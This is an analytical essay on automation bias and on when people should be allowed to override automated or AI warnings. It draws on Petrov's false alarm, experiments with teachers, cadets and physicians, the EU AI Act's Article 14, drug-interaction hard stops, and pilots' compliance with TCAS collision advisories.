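Petrov didn't know about the clouds, but he knew things that the computers' analysis didn't include. He expected an American attack to be massive, and thought nobody would start a war with five missiles. The alert had also passed 28 or 29 levels of checks, which seemed to him too good to be true. In an interview reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015), he added that ground radar, which he trusted more than the satellites, had not confirmed a launch.

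The point about the five missiles is probably the strongest. Radar could detect missiles only well after launch, so at first it would have shown nothing even in a real attack. The repeated alarms were also weaker evidence than they seemed, because they all came from one satellite, and whatever caused one false report could easily have caused five.

Petrov put the odds that the warning was real at 50-50, so his decision was justified only because a needless retaliation would have been far worse than losing a few minutes. He may not have been the last safeguard. A retired Russian general told the Associated Press that the leadership would have waited for radar confirmation, and Forden and colleagues think the alert may have gone up the chain of command automatically. None of this makes his reading of the evidence less sound.

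Stanislav Petrov's incentives favoured obeying the warning. He told the BBC that nobody would have objected if he had passed the alert on. After he overrode it, he faced an investigation and a reprimand for mistakes in the logbook. He believed his colleagues, who were professional soldiers, would have reported an attack.

### Two kinds of automation bias

Petrov avoided automation bias, which *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines as over-relying on an automated system. People show this bias when they give a system's output more weight than its record and the other evidence justify. Someone who follows a usually reliable warning, with no reason to doubt it, has made a sensible decision even if the warning turns out to be false.

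Relying too much on automated warnings leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong output. For example, an engineer at the online shop cancels a harmless job because of a mistaken flag that a glance at the logs would have corrected. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because no alert came. For example, the engineer deletes a live database without checking who uses it, assuming the AI would have flagged any problem.

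The British Post Office scandal is a large-scale example of errors of commission. A faulty accounting system showed money missing from local branches, and 736 people who ran them were wrongfully prosecuted. Those responsible found it easier to believe that hundreds of branch operators were thieves than that the software was wrong.

The first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, is closer to an error of omission. The system failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky while the driver was watching a film. The driver trusted the automation too much but also gave its warnings too little weight, having ignored several alerts to keep hands on the wheel.

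### How often people follow a wrong output

Recent experiments mostly test commission, and they disagree about how common it is. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a student's work. The teachers saw which of the five answers were right, along with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. Some reviewed a student with four right answers, who deserved 8, and others reviewed a student with one, who deserved 2, so the proposed mark was either too harsh or too lenient. The researchers attributed it at random to a colleague or an AI, and the teachers then gave their own marks.

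When the proposed mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up 1.4 points from the fair mark on average, compared with 1.6 points for those who thought it came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers put the gap at 0.3 points, or 22%. When the proposed mark was too lenient, it made no significant difference whether teachers thought it came from a colleague or an AI.

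An extra 0.3 points is a small error on a ten-point scale. It's more worrying that both groups left so much of the original three-point error in place, even though they could see which answers were right. Overly harsh marks were the only errors that teachers corrected less when they thought an AI had made them. This matters for warnings because a harsh mark resembles a false alarm, since both indicate a problem that isn't there.

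The researchers suggest that teachers took strictness as a sign of competence. But teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague even when the mark was harsh, which fits that explanation poorly. The effect seemed strongest among teachers who were younger, more educated and more confident with technology, though the differences between groups were uncertain.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) found less obedience among future army officers. They compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were similar in age and education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. Most then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

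In the easier rounds, where people could check the advice against the picture, the public switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. These are percentages of all trials, including those in which the AI was right. For trials in which it was wrong, the researchers' model gives about 18% for the public and 8% for the cadets.

Military training may explain the difference, but the study can't show that it does. The cadets knew more about AI and were better at the task from the start, though the statistical model adjusted for both. They also took part in 2025, while the public took part in 2022, before chatbots were common.

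The paper's estimate that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials is probably much too high. At that rate, undue distrust would be a far bigger problem than obedience. The estimate counts people who received correct advice and didn't switch, and the total number of trials is close to the number of all easy rounds with AI advice. It therefore seems to include many people who were already right and had nothing to change.

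Physicians in a simulated intensive care unit caught most of the bad advice they received. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 physicians each assessed six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. They chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw doses that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had written these recommendations and made two of each physician's six dangerous. The researchers asked the physicians whether they would stop the AI if it were about to give its doses automatically.

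The physicians stopped 83% of the dangerous recommendations, or 92% if requests for a senior opinion are counted as stops. They also stopped 29% of the safe ones, which were twice as numerous, so about 44 of the 107 stops blocked safe treatment. If only one recommendation in 100 were dangerous and these rates stayed the same, about 97% of stops would block safe treatment.

Physicians would probably find it harder to reject dangerous recommendations in real conditions. The dangerous doses in the study were extreme, the physicians had no time pressure, and they knew that nobody had yet tested the AI in live use. A researcher playing a nurse tried up to three times to change each physician's mind about one dangerous recommendation. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior, went from stopping it to accepting it.

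The results probably differ partly because the cadets and physicians gave their own answers before they saw the AI's, while the teachers saw the proposed mark first. Deutsch and Gerard's students also conformed less when they had written down their own judgement. The size of the error may matter too, since a wildly wrong dose is easier to spot than a mark that is three points too low. These explanations are guesses, because none of the three experiments varied the order or the size of the error.

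People also do not always defer more to machines than to humans. The cadets changed their answers about as often after advice from an AI (6.5% of the time) as after advice from a human analyst (6.1%). Describing the adviser as well tested had a larger effect, nearly doubling how often they changed their answers.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight. Their performance did improve when they had information that the AI lacked. The right to override is therefore most useful where people know something that the machine doesn't, as Petrov did about how a nuclear war would start.

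### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that build high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on the system. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output in any situation, and to halt it with a stop button or something similar.

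Article 14 adds a two-person check for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. The check does not apply to police, migration, border or asylum work where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Agencies that do this work are among the most likely users of such systems, so the exception could remove much of the protection.

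None of these duties applies yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, they now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed fields such as biometrics, employment and education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. The two-person check applies from the earlier date.

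Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) note in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names. They object that the duty to make overseers aware of it falls on providers, while the bias arises in the organisations that use the systems. They also expect the duty to be hard to enforce, because proving bias requires knowing what the right decision would have been. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) also treats it as an open problem to define when oversight is effective or when overseers recognise their own bias.

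Awareness may not change behaviour much. "It's not enough to just tell people AI can be wrong," Megalokonomou, one of the researchers behind the teacher experiment, said in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*. She thinks people need to see how their judgement is likely to fail and build the habit of challenging AI.

Article 14 contains nothing comparable about deference to superiors, and doesn't mention managers, rank or pressure from colleagues. The two-person check comes closest, because both people need authority and must verify the match separately. On a strict reading, one couldn't just endorse the other's verdict. But the two could still be a manager and a subordinate who depends on that manager for promotion.

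Elsewhere, the Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to give their overseers the necessary authority and support. A regulator might use that rule against a company whose overseers can't contradict their managers, but the rule doesn't describe this problem or require anyone to watch for it.

This gap matters most when the AI's output is a warning. Article 14 then protects someone who wants to disregard the warning, but not someone who wants to heed it when a manager says to go ahead. The shop's database check probably isn't a high-risk system under the Act, but an employer or school that uses a high-risk system could have the same problem.

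### Which measures help with both errors

Organisations can build in too much trust in either the machine or the human. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita describe the US Army's use of the Patriot missile system as biased towards the machine, and the US Navy's use of its AEGIS combat system as biased towards the human. Trusting the human does not guarantee safety. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, AEGIS had correctly identified the airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress.

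Many measures reduce one error by increasing the other. At the strict setting, the shop's staff see 18 warnings a month, of which 8 are true and 10 are false. The response rates below are invented:

| Measure | True warnings heeded | False alarms heeded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 60% | 60% | 4.8 dangerous commands stopped, 6 harmless ones held up |
| Make the warning more forceful | 90% | 90% | 7.2 stopped, 9 held up |
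| Tell staff that the AI is often wrong | 30% | 30% | 2.4 stopped, 3 held up |
| Show staff which programs still need the data | 90% | 20% | 7.2 stopped, 2 held up |

The second and third measures change how readily staff obey warnings, but they don't help staff tell true warnings from false ones. Only the last measure reduces both the risk of obeying a false warning and the risk of ignoring a true one.

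Telling people that an AI makes mistakes may help them resist its wrong advice, but it could also lead them to dismiss good advice. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), people classified invented tissue samples with help from an AI that made systematic mistakes. They followed fewer of its wrong suggestions when told it was wrong 20% of the time than when told it was right 80% of the time. In a later experiment, though, people warned about AI errors still made more mistakes with the AI than others made without it. The paper also cites work by Kim and Song, in which people became less willing to accept an AI's recommendations after learning its accuracy, however the researchers worded it.

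Evidence that recipients can check should help with both errors, but only if they look at it. Festor and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 19 of the physicians in their study. The physicians looked at the AI's screen more when its advice was dangerous, but they didn't look more at its explanations or return to the patient's chart. The facts shown with a warning, such as the time of the last billing read, should therefore be hard to miss and shouldn't depend on the AI's reasoning.

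A second source helps most if it is unlikely to make the same mistake as the first. According to Forden and colleagues, the year after Petrov's false alarm the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite to watch the American missile fields from a very different angle, so that sunlight couldn't cause false readings in both at once. RFE/RL quotes a statement by Russia's UN mission that any decision to use nuclear weapons needs confirmation from several systems. In the shop, a second AI that reads the same logs could mistake the same test script for a billing program, but the billing team's own schedule would show the error.

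People can easily overestimate how much a second opinion adds. In a study by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists treated the AI's predictions as statistically independent of their own information, one of the errors that kept them from benefiting from the AI.

Requiring two sources to agree before anyone acts also means missing more real dangers. If two independent detectors each catch 80% of dangerous commands, they will both flag only 64% of them. Waiting for the second source can leave less time to respond. The Soviet satellites were meant to give about 30 minutes' warning and the radars about 15, so waiting for radar would have used up half of the available time. Where a delay does little harm, as with most deletions, it's safer to hold the job on the first warning and use the second source to decide whether to release it.

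Another possibility is to remove bad outputs before anyone sees them. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* proposes a second model to do this, but tests it only with simulated clinicians. Such a model could spare people many false alarms, though it would also hide some true warnings.

Practice with both true and false warnings may improve judgement more directly. Staff may learn to distrust the AI if they practise only on its mistakes, or to obey it if they practise only on real dangers. They will also have the same incentive to obey that Petrov had if managers discipline people for overriding true warnings but never ask about the harm done by obeying false ones.

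## Deciding which warnings a person may override

Better evidence and practice can help staff override fewer true warnings and obey fewer false ones, but staff will still make some errors of both kinds. Designers therefore have to decide, for each kind of warning, whether anyone may override it and, if so, who.

### A break-even test

The examples of the careful and careless heads of engineering showed that a right to override is worthwhile when it prevents more loss from needless stops than it causes through harm. To apply that test to other cases, let *p* be the chance that a warning is true, *c* the chance that a person overrides a false warning, and *m* the chance that they override a true one. Let *F* be the loss from a needless stop and *H* the loss from the harm.

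Each warning then brings an average saving of (1 − *p*)*cF* and an average cost of *pmH*, so the right pays when

(1 − *p*)*cF* > *pmH*.

The two sides are equal when *m* = (1 − *p*)*cF* ÷ (*pH*), so this is the highest rate of wrong overrides a designer can accept.

Suppose 20% of warnings are true, staff release 90% of the harmless actions, and the harm is 20 times as bad as a needless stop. With *p* = 0.2, *c* = 0.9, *F* = 1 and *H* = 20, the benefit of allowing overrides is 0.8 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.72 and the expected harm is 0.2 × *m* × 20 = 4*m*. The two are equal when *m* = 0.18.

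An engineer who decides alone might wrongly override 10% of true warnings. Over 100 warnings, the right to override then prevents 72 units of loss and causes 40, a net gain of 32. If social pressure raises the share of true warnings wrongly overridden, *m*, to 0.4, the right causes 160 units of loss, for a net loss of 88. Pressure might also lead the engineer to release more harmless actions, but releasing all of them would prevent only 80 units of loss.

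A boss doesn't have to be extreme to cause this. Suppose the engineer would heed 90% of true warnings if left alone, but gives way half the time when the head of engineering says to go ahead, as half the teams did in Delaloye's resuscitation study. If the head wrongly approves two-thirds of the commands that the engineer would have stopped, *m* reaches 0.4. The right to override stops being worthwhile well before that, once the head wrongly approves a little more than one in six.

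### Granting the right for some warnings only

The harm from a mistake can vary widely between commands even when it averages 20. Suppose that 80 of the 100 warnings concern data with a tested backup, where a mistake causes a harm of 2, and the other 20 concern data with no current backup, where it causes a harm of 92. The average is still 20. The table shows the gain or loss from allowing overrides in each group, in units of one needless stop.

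| | Tested backup (80 warnings) | No current backup (20 warnings) | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer decides alone (*m* = 0.1) | +54 | −22 | +32 |
| Engineer under pressure (*m* = 0.4) | +45 | −133 | −88 |

If a company lets the engineer override warnings only where there is a tested backup, it gains 54 instead of 32 in the first case, and gains 45 instead of losing 88 in the second. Social pressure makes little difference under this rule, because an engineer who gives in to it can only cause mistakes that the company can undo. The formula is more useful for deciding which warnings people may override than for deciding whether people in general should have that right.

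### What the formula leaves out

Nobody knows *m* before testing it, and experiments on obedience give a wide range of values, so a designer should check whether the answer would still hold if *m* were high. The harms are also uncertain, and the people estimating them may be more exposed to some than to others. An engineer feels the effect of a needless stop the same afternoon, but most of the harm from lost records may fall on customers.

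Averages also suit losses that a company can absorb repeatedly. If one wrong deletion would close the business, a small average gain does not justify the risk. In medicine, *F* may be as serious as *H*, because a block can keep a patient from a drug they need.

The formula assumes that people can't get around a block. People who find one intolerable may split a command into harmless-looking pieces or switch the check off, as many Claude Code users did with their permission prompts. The formula also leaves out what a company learns from overrides. When several engineers release the same kind of job for the same good reason, the designer can identify the false alarm and fix it.

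Most importantly, the formula compares a right to override with only one alternative, a block that nobody can lift. Several other arrangements fall between these two, and one goes beyond the block.

| Arrangement | What happens after a warning | How the action can go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | The action continues unless someone stops it | Nobody has to do anything |
| Override by the recipient | The action waits | The recipient confirms it |
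| Override by another person | The action waits | An authorised person releases it |
| Absolute hard stop | The action stays blocked | It can't, unless someone changes the system or the facts |
| Automatic action | The system acts to avert the danger | Someone has to step in and take over |

### Advice, and a second person's agreement

Warnings that only advise can change what people do when they reach someone whose job is to check. *The evidence for the effectiveness of safety alerts*, a systematic review, found improvements in all five studies that measured the effect of alerts shown to pharmacists as they enter orders. One was a randomised trial of alerts based on patients' laboratory results. Under usual care, 49% of the targeted prescriptions were for the wrong dose or for a drug the patient should have avoided, compared with 33% when pharmacists saw the alerts. In another study, pharmacies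 dispensed eight dangerous pairs of drugs 31% less often after the alerts began.

Even in the trial, a third of prescriptions were still wrong. The wider evidence on prescribing alerts is also weak. According to *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, only two of the randomised trials it reviewed concealed which group the next participant would join, and only about a fifth of the before-and-after studies allowed for seasonal changes.

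Making the recipient confirm the action forces them to pause, but they may pause only very briefly. The testers in Anthropic's trial approved 86% of the dangerous commands.

Requiring a second person to agree can greatly lower *m* if that person judges the warning independently. The engineer under pressure releases 90% of harmless actions and 40% of dangerous ones. Suppose a colleague must also agree, and approves 90% of the harmless actions and 30% of the dangerous ones that the engineer would release. Together they release 81% of harmless actions and 12% of dangerous ones. At the original costs, allowing overrides then gains about 17 units per 100 warnings instead of losing 88.

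If the colleague approves whatever the engineer sends, the loss is 88 again. If the second person is the head of engineering who applied the pressure, the company has given the override to the person who caused the problem.

### A hard stop that delayed treatment

Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania ran a trial of a stronger block on prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. Brian Strom, who led the work, told Penn Medicine that this was one of the very few drug interactions "that have been shown to matter", so it seemed a good candidate for a block.

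The trial randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two hospitals to two groups. For one group, a "nearly hard stop" blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. The other group had the hospitals' usual arrangement, in which a pharmacist intervened. The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians gave the desired response to 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) with the nearly hard stop and 20 of 148 (13.5%) under the usual arrangement.

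The university's ethics board first rejected the study because it thought the block was so certain to work that denying it to the control group would be wrong. After six months the board ended the trial early. Four patients in the near-hard-stop group had waited for drugs they needed, two for warfarin and two for the antibiotic. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. None of the four patients came to harm.

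The block succeeded by the trial's own measure, but that measure counted whether doctors complied, not whether they judged well. Doctors who rightly insisted on both drugs were counted as failures, and giving up a drug that the patient needed counted as a desired response. Some patients do need both drugs, including some with HIV, and Strom said that about 300 patients a year at the hospitals still received both.

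A rough calculation shows how hard the ethics board's decision was. If clinicians facing the near-hard stop had reordered as often as the control group, they would have reordered about 85 more times. The researchers found four delays caused by the block, or one for about every 21 reorders it prevented. The block prevented fewer than two serious bleeds if one in 50 of those reorders would have caused one, but 17 if one in five would have. The trial was too short to show which rate is closer to the truth.

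The delays happened even though clinicians could override the block. An override that is slow or awkward enough can do much the same damage as having none, so a designer should count the time it takes as part of *F*.

The pharmacists' result is surprising because prescribers were persuaded 61.6% of the time in Hussain and colleagues' review, where most of the arrangements relied on pharmacists. The ten-minute limit may explain some of the gap, since a pharmacist's call after fifteen minutes could not have affected the figure. After the trial, the hospitals went back to having a pharmacist call.

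Clinicians may accept hard stops more readily when they are rare. In an article about a review of hard stops in health records, TechTarget mentions one study that attributed clinicians' acceptance to how seldom the stops appeared. The reviewers thought hard stops had an important role but warned hospitals to look for harm and to involve users in the design.

The online shop has an advantage over a hospital here because it can block a deletion until a fresh backup exists, then lift the block automatically. The engineer loses an hour but doesn't have to persuade anyone, and the head of engineering can't waive the requirement remotely.

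### A warning that outranks the controller

Pilots on a collision course don't have time to argue about a warning, as people deciding on a deletion do, so aviation rules settle in advance which instruction they must follow. After the Überlingen collision, in which one crew followed a controller and the other followed TCAS, the collision-avoidance system, the rules gave TCAS priority. Guidance from IATA, the airlines' trade association, requires crews to respond at once to a resolution advisory (a TCAS instruction to climb, descend or level off), even if it contradicts a controller. The only exception is when obeying would endanger the aircraft.

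The formula shows why such a rule can be right even if most advisories are unnecessary. Suppose that one advisory in 1,000 prevents a collision, and that pilots who were free to choose would override 90% of the needless advisories and 10% of the vital ones. Letting them choose would be better only if a collision were less than about 9,000 times as bad as a needless manoeuvre. A needless manoeuvre is usually a small change of height, while a collision can kill everyone on both aircraft.

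A rule doesn't guarantee that people follow it. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used a year of radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. Aircraft transponders report advisories to the ground, so the researchers could compare each one with what the aircraft did next. They examined 1,176 advisories that lasted at least eight seconds and could score 1,032 of them.

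By the strictest measure, which was reaching the required vertical speed within eight seconds, crews followed only 38% of the warnings correctly. They responded too weakly to 24% and too strongly to 5%. In the remaining 34%, they were apparently flying in the opposite direction from the system's instruction.

That would be alarming if a third of crews were doing what the Tupolev did at Überlingen. They almost certainly weren't.

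### Why the figures for opposite manoeuvres disagree

Published figures for opposite responses range from 1% to 34%. FlightGlobal, reporting on the first edition of the radar study, gave 33% overall and up to 22% for orders to climb or descend. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA not followed*, a one-page summary of a pilot survey by the European air traffic agency, gives 6%. The main figures count different things:

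| Opposite responses | Out of which advisories | What counts as opposite |
|---|---|---|
| 34% | Those lasting at least 8 seconds | The aircraft is moving the wrong way after 8 seconds |
| 17% | Those lasting at least 12 seconds | The aircraft is moving the wrong way after 12 seconds |
| 11% | Those lasting at least 16 seconds | The aircraft is moving the wrong way after 16 seconds |
| 1% | Those lasting at least 8 seconds | The crew changed the vertical speed in the wrong direction |
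| 6% | Those that pilots said they hadn't followed precisely | The pilot's own account |

The top three rows use what Michalski and Drozdowski call Method A, which is based only on how the aircraft is moving when time is up. Most advisories in the study were orders to level off, and crews often received them while climbing or descending fast. In the cases the researchers examined more closely, vertical speed averaged more than 2,100 feet a minute.

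International standards allow a pilot five seconds to react, and then assume a manoeuvre that changes the vertical speed by about 480 feet a minute every second. A pilot who was climbing at 2,100 feet a minute and responded exactly as the standards assume could still be climbing at about 650 feet a minute after eight seconds. Method A can record that as an opposite response. Michalski and Drozdowski found that most of the responses they had classed as opposite were late or unfinished ones like this.

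Method B, in the fourth row, measures whether the crew changed the vertical speed in the right direction and quickly enough, given the time they needed. By that measure, 55% followed the advisory properly, 31% responded weakly, 9% didn't respond, 4% responded too strongly and 1% went the wrong way. The researchers think Method A may exaggerate the number of opposite responses, but say that only recordings from the aircraft could confirm this. IATA recommends Method B and planned to add the method to its safety dashboard for airlines in 2025.

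*Network Manager Operational Safety Study*, which reports the survey in full, shows that the survey's 6% is also the share of opposite responses only among cases in which pilots had not followed an advisory precisely (8 of 139). Since pilots failed to follow about 11% of advisories, opposite responses made up roughly 0.6% of the total, close to Method B's 1%. The full study also gives 15% as the share of pilots who had failed to follow at least one advisory, whereas the one-page summary gives it as the share of advisories not followed.

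The compliance problem remains after these corrections. Even under Method B, nearly half of the responses were inadequate in some way. Compliance was worst for orders to climb or descend, the kind that the Tupolev and DHL crews received. No more than about a third of crews followed these orders correctly under either method. Under Method B, crews did the opposite of what they were told only for these orders, in about 3% of cases.

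In the few close encounters that the researchers could compare, the crew's response seemed to affect how far apart the aircraft passed. The vertical gap averaged 407 feet when crews followed an order to descend, and 60 feet in the two cases classed as opposite responses under Method A. Six aircraft are far too few for a reliable estimate of the difference.

### What pilots say about their reasons

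The radar study didn't examine why crews responded as they did, so its 38% figure doesn't show how many preferred a controller's instruction. The pilot survey is better evidence of that. According to *TCAS RA Survey*, a summary of the project, earlier estimates of how often crews ignored advisories had ranged from 1% to 35%. About 3,800 pilots replied, and 1,387 of them had received an advisory in the previous five years.

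Pilots gave 131 reasons for not following an advisory. In 59 cases (45%), they had seen the other aircraft and decided to avoid it by eye. In 20, the advisory had ended before they could respond, and in 14 they were too near the ground. Only 5 of the reasons (3.8%) were conflicting instructions from a controller, and 6 were distrust of the system. In the study's assessment, about 38% of the reasons might be legitimate.

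Pilots chose whether to take part, and someone who had broken the best-known lesson of Überlingen might not want to admit it. Still, if these answers are even roughly right, when pilots set advisories aside, it is mostly because they trust their own eyes. Sometimes they are right to, but the pilots' association IFALPA warned, in FlightGlobal's report, that the aircraft a pilot sees may not be the one on the display.

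Another explanation involves the controller less directly. One aircraft may be climbing and another descending towards levels 1,000 feet apart, as controllers intended. TCAS has no information about their plans to level off, so it predicts a collision from their current speeds. *What's going on up there?* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020) describes this as a common scenario in crowded European airspace. The later study mentions a widespread belief that pilots delay responding until they reach the level the controller gave them. A pilot who does this relies on a plan that is usually sound, but the approach fails when someone has the plan wrong.

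That happened over Switzerland in June 2011, nine years after Überlingen. FlightGlobal reports that a business jet was climbing and a Germanwings Airbus was descending towards it because controllers had entered the wrong cleared level for the Airbus in their computer. Both crews began to follow their advisories. A controller who believed there was no time to consult anyone then told the business jet to descend. Its pilots stopped climbing and obeyed, although TCAS continued to issue climb advisories for another 18 seconds. At their closest, the aircraft were 0.6 nautical miles apart horizontally and 50 feet vertically.

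Some pilots still defer to authority despite the priority rule, even though they train for this exact conflict. But in the survey at least, this deference accounts for few of the failures, and the rule doesn't help when a pilot responds too slowly or too gently.

### Letting the autopilot respond

Automatic action deals directly with slow and weak responses. Pilots traditionally had to disconnect the autopilot when an advisory came, then fly a precise manoeuvre using an indicator they rarely looked at. They often overreacted, according to FlightGlobal. *SPR for automatic responses to ACAS RAs*, from SESAR, Europe's air traffic research programme, gives pilots' inexact responses as the reason for connecting TCAS to the autopilot.

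Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* describes the company's version, which arms itself when TCAS first announces nearby traffic. If an advisory follows, the autopilot steers the aircraft to a vertical speed just inside the safe range. When the danger has passed, the autopilot returns the aircraft gently towards its original altitude. Pilots can also fly the manoeuvre by hand with guidance on their display, or go back to the ordinary procedure at any time.

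The crew therefore keeps its right to override, but the autopilot now follows the warning if they do nothing, instead of requiring them to respond manually. Airbus analysed more than 130,000 flights by two of its aircraft types and found that crews left the autopilot on in 91% of advisories.

The 91% isn't directly comparable with the radar study's 55%, because it measures whether crews left the autopilot on, not whether the aircraft flew the manoeuvre correctly. Airbus also sells the system, and support from other sources comes mainly from modelling. In a SESAR validation study, automatic responses that began within four seconds made TCAS significantly safer, whatever level of pilot compliance the researchers assumed without automation.

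The system spread slowly at first. *Autopilot/Flight Director (AP/FD) TCAS capability* reports that about a third of Airbus A320-family and A330 aircraft had it in September 2021. Crews still need to practise the manual procedure because some aircraft lack the system and it can fail on those that have it.

Any automatic response also depends on the system being in the right mode. Michalski and Drozdowski found that, over 14 days, 0.6% of airline flights spent at least five minutes at higher altitudes in a mode that announces traffic but gives no instructions to avoid it. They think most of the crews had chosen the mode by mistake. The display still shows other aircraft, so a crew may not notice that they won't get instructions.

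Automatic action suits TCAS because the manoeuvre is small and easy to reverse, and because waiting for a person may take longer than the aircraft has. Neither reason applies to a system that automatically calls the police about a ChatGPT user. For the shop, a good automatic action would be to copy the database whenever the AI flags a deletion. The copy lowers *H* enough that an engineer can reasonably have the right to decide, though it doesn't settle whether the deletion is safe.

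### Who feels responsible when there is no choice

Organisations often keep a person in charge so that someone will answer for the result. A system that leaves that person too little to decide could defeat that purpose. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 274 people who watched over a simulated delivery drone.

Each participant saw ten short videos in which the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather or a broken camera. An alarm sounded, and ten seconds later six actions appeared. Participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the group, a supposed AI left all six available or greyed out unsafe ones, leaving four, two or one. The correct action was always among those left, except in the final video, where every action led to a crash. Participants then rated how responsible they felt for the crash.

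People with a single option felt less responsible than people with two, four or six. Having two options instead of six made no significant difference. People with one option also felt they had understood less and had done less to cause the crash, but they didn't hold the AI's developer significantly more responsible.

Accuracy followed the same pattern, rising only in the group with one option, which also decided faster. Cutting the choices from six to two produced no significant improvement, which surprised the researchers.

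The gain in accuracy came from the experiment's design, because the AI was always right in the nine videos that counted towards accuracy, and so people did best when they could do little except agree with it. If an AI left people with the wrong option one time in ten, the same design would lead to a crash one time in ten unless people rejected that option. Participants rejected all the actions in fewer than 2% of decisions. They were also novices with nothing at stake, and the study measured how responsible they felt, which may differ from how responsible a court or an employer would hold them.

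Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without weakening people's sense of responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains. They warn against pseudo-choices, which look like decisions but can't change the outcome. The shop's engineer would face a pseudo-choice between "approve" and "cancel" if cancelling only sent the deletion to someone who always approved it. If the company wants to hold the engineer responsible for lost records, cancelling must be able to prevent the loss.

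## Designing the override procedure

If people are allowed to override a warning, the designer must decide what steps they have to take to do so. People wrongly override true warnings out of habit, misplaced trust in someone senior, or fear, and a step that helps with one of these may not help with the others. Every step also takes time, and staff who find a step pointless soon learn to complete it without thinking. A good procedure therefore has few steps and applies only to the warnings that matter most.

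### Who decides

The head of engineering wants the migration finished, so they are a poor choice to decide whether a warning should delay it. Rush's position at OceanGate was an extreme case of the same problem.

Gaube and colleagues distinguish the people who carry out a task with an AI system from the people who oversee it, and argue that an organisation has to assign the overseers explicitly. In the online shop, the engineer and the head both carry out the task. If someone outside the project, such as the duty manager in operations, decides whether to override the warning, a frightened engineer no longer has to refuse the boss, and the head's "go ahead" no longer releases the job. This does little to stop people dismissing warnings out of habit, since a duty manager who receives 500 a month will click through them too.

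The main drawback of having someone outside the project decide is that they know less about it. The billing team knows more, but its incentive is the opposite of the project team's. Refusing a deletion protects billing's records and has no downside for billing, so a billing manager would probably hold up many harmless jobs. It seems better to ask billing for facts and leave the decision to someone who is responsible for both lost data and late projects.

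The separation can easily become a formality. If the head of engineering chooses the duty manager or influences their promotion, the duty manager will tend to approve what the head wants. Gaube and colleagues warn about oversight that makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. A duty manager who would take the blame for a lost database but can't refuse the head is in that position.

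### Judging before hearing the senior person

The engineer should record a judgement before asking the head. Deutsch and Gerard's line-matching experiment suggests that this makes people less likely to defer out of either trust or fear, and that it helps most when the answer stays on record. Other people should therefore be able to see the engineer's note, and nobody should be able to delete it unnoticed.

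The note can be a single line, such as "Hold. Billing read this at 10:20 and I don't know why." But people who have put a view on record may defend it after the facts change, so the form could also include a field for what would change the engineer's mind. An engineer who has written "I'd release it if billing has moved" can accept that news from the head without embarrassment.

Some engineers will phone the head first and write down what the head told them. The shop can't prevent this entirely, but it can put the question on the same screen as the warning and keep the "request approval" button inactive until the engineer answers.

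### Empty and false reasons

Many systems make people give a reason for an override, but hospital records show that an ordinary reason field does very little to interrupt habit or reduce misplaced trust. Having to name a fact should do both, because the person must stop and look for one, and other people can then check it.

*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.2 million overrides at two Saudi hospitals. Physicians had to pick a reason from a menu, but 37.7% of the time they picked the option "no overridden reason selected". In another 43.3% of cases they chose "physician approved override", which records only that the override happened. Of the few reasons they typed themselves, 68% were nonsense such as "Gjgfh". Some of the readable ones, such as "allowed by doctor", cited a person's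 permission rather than a fact about the patient.

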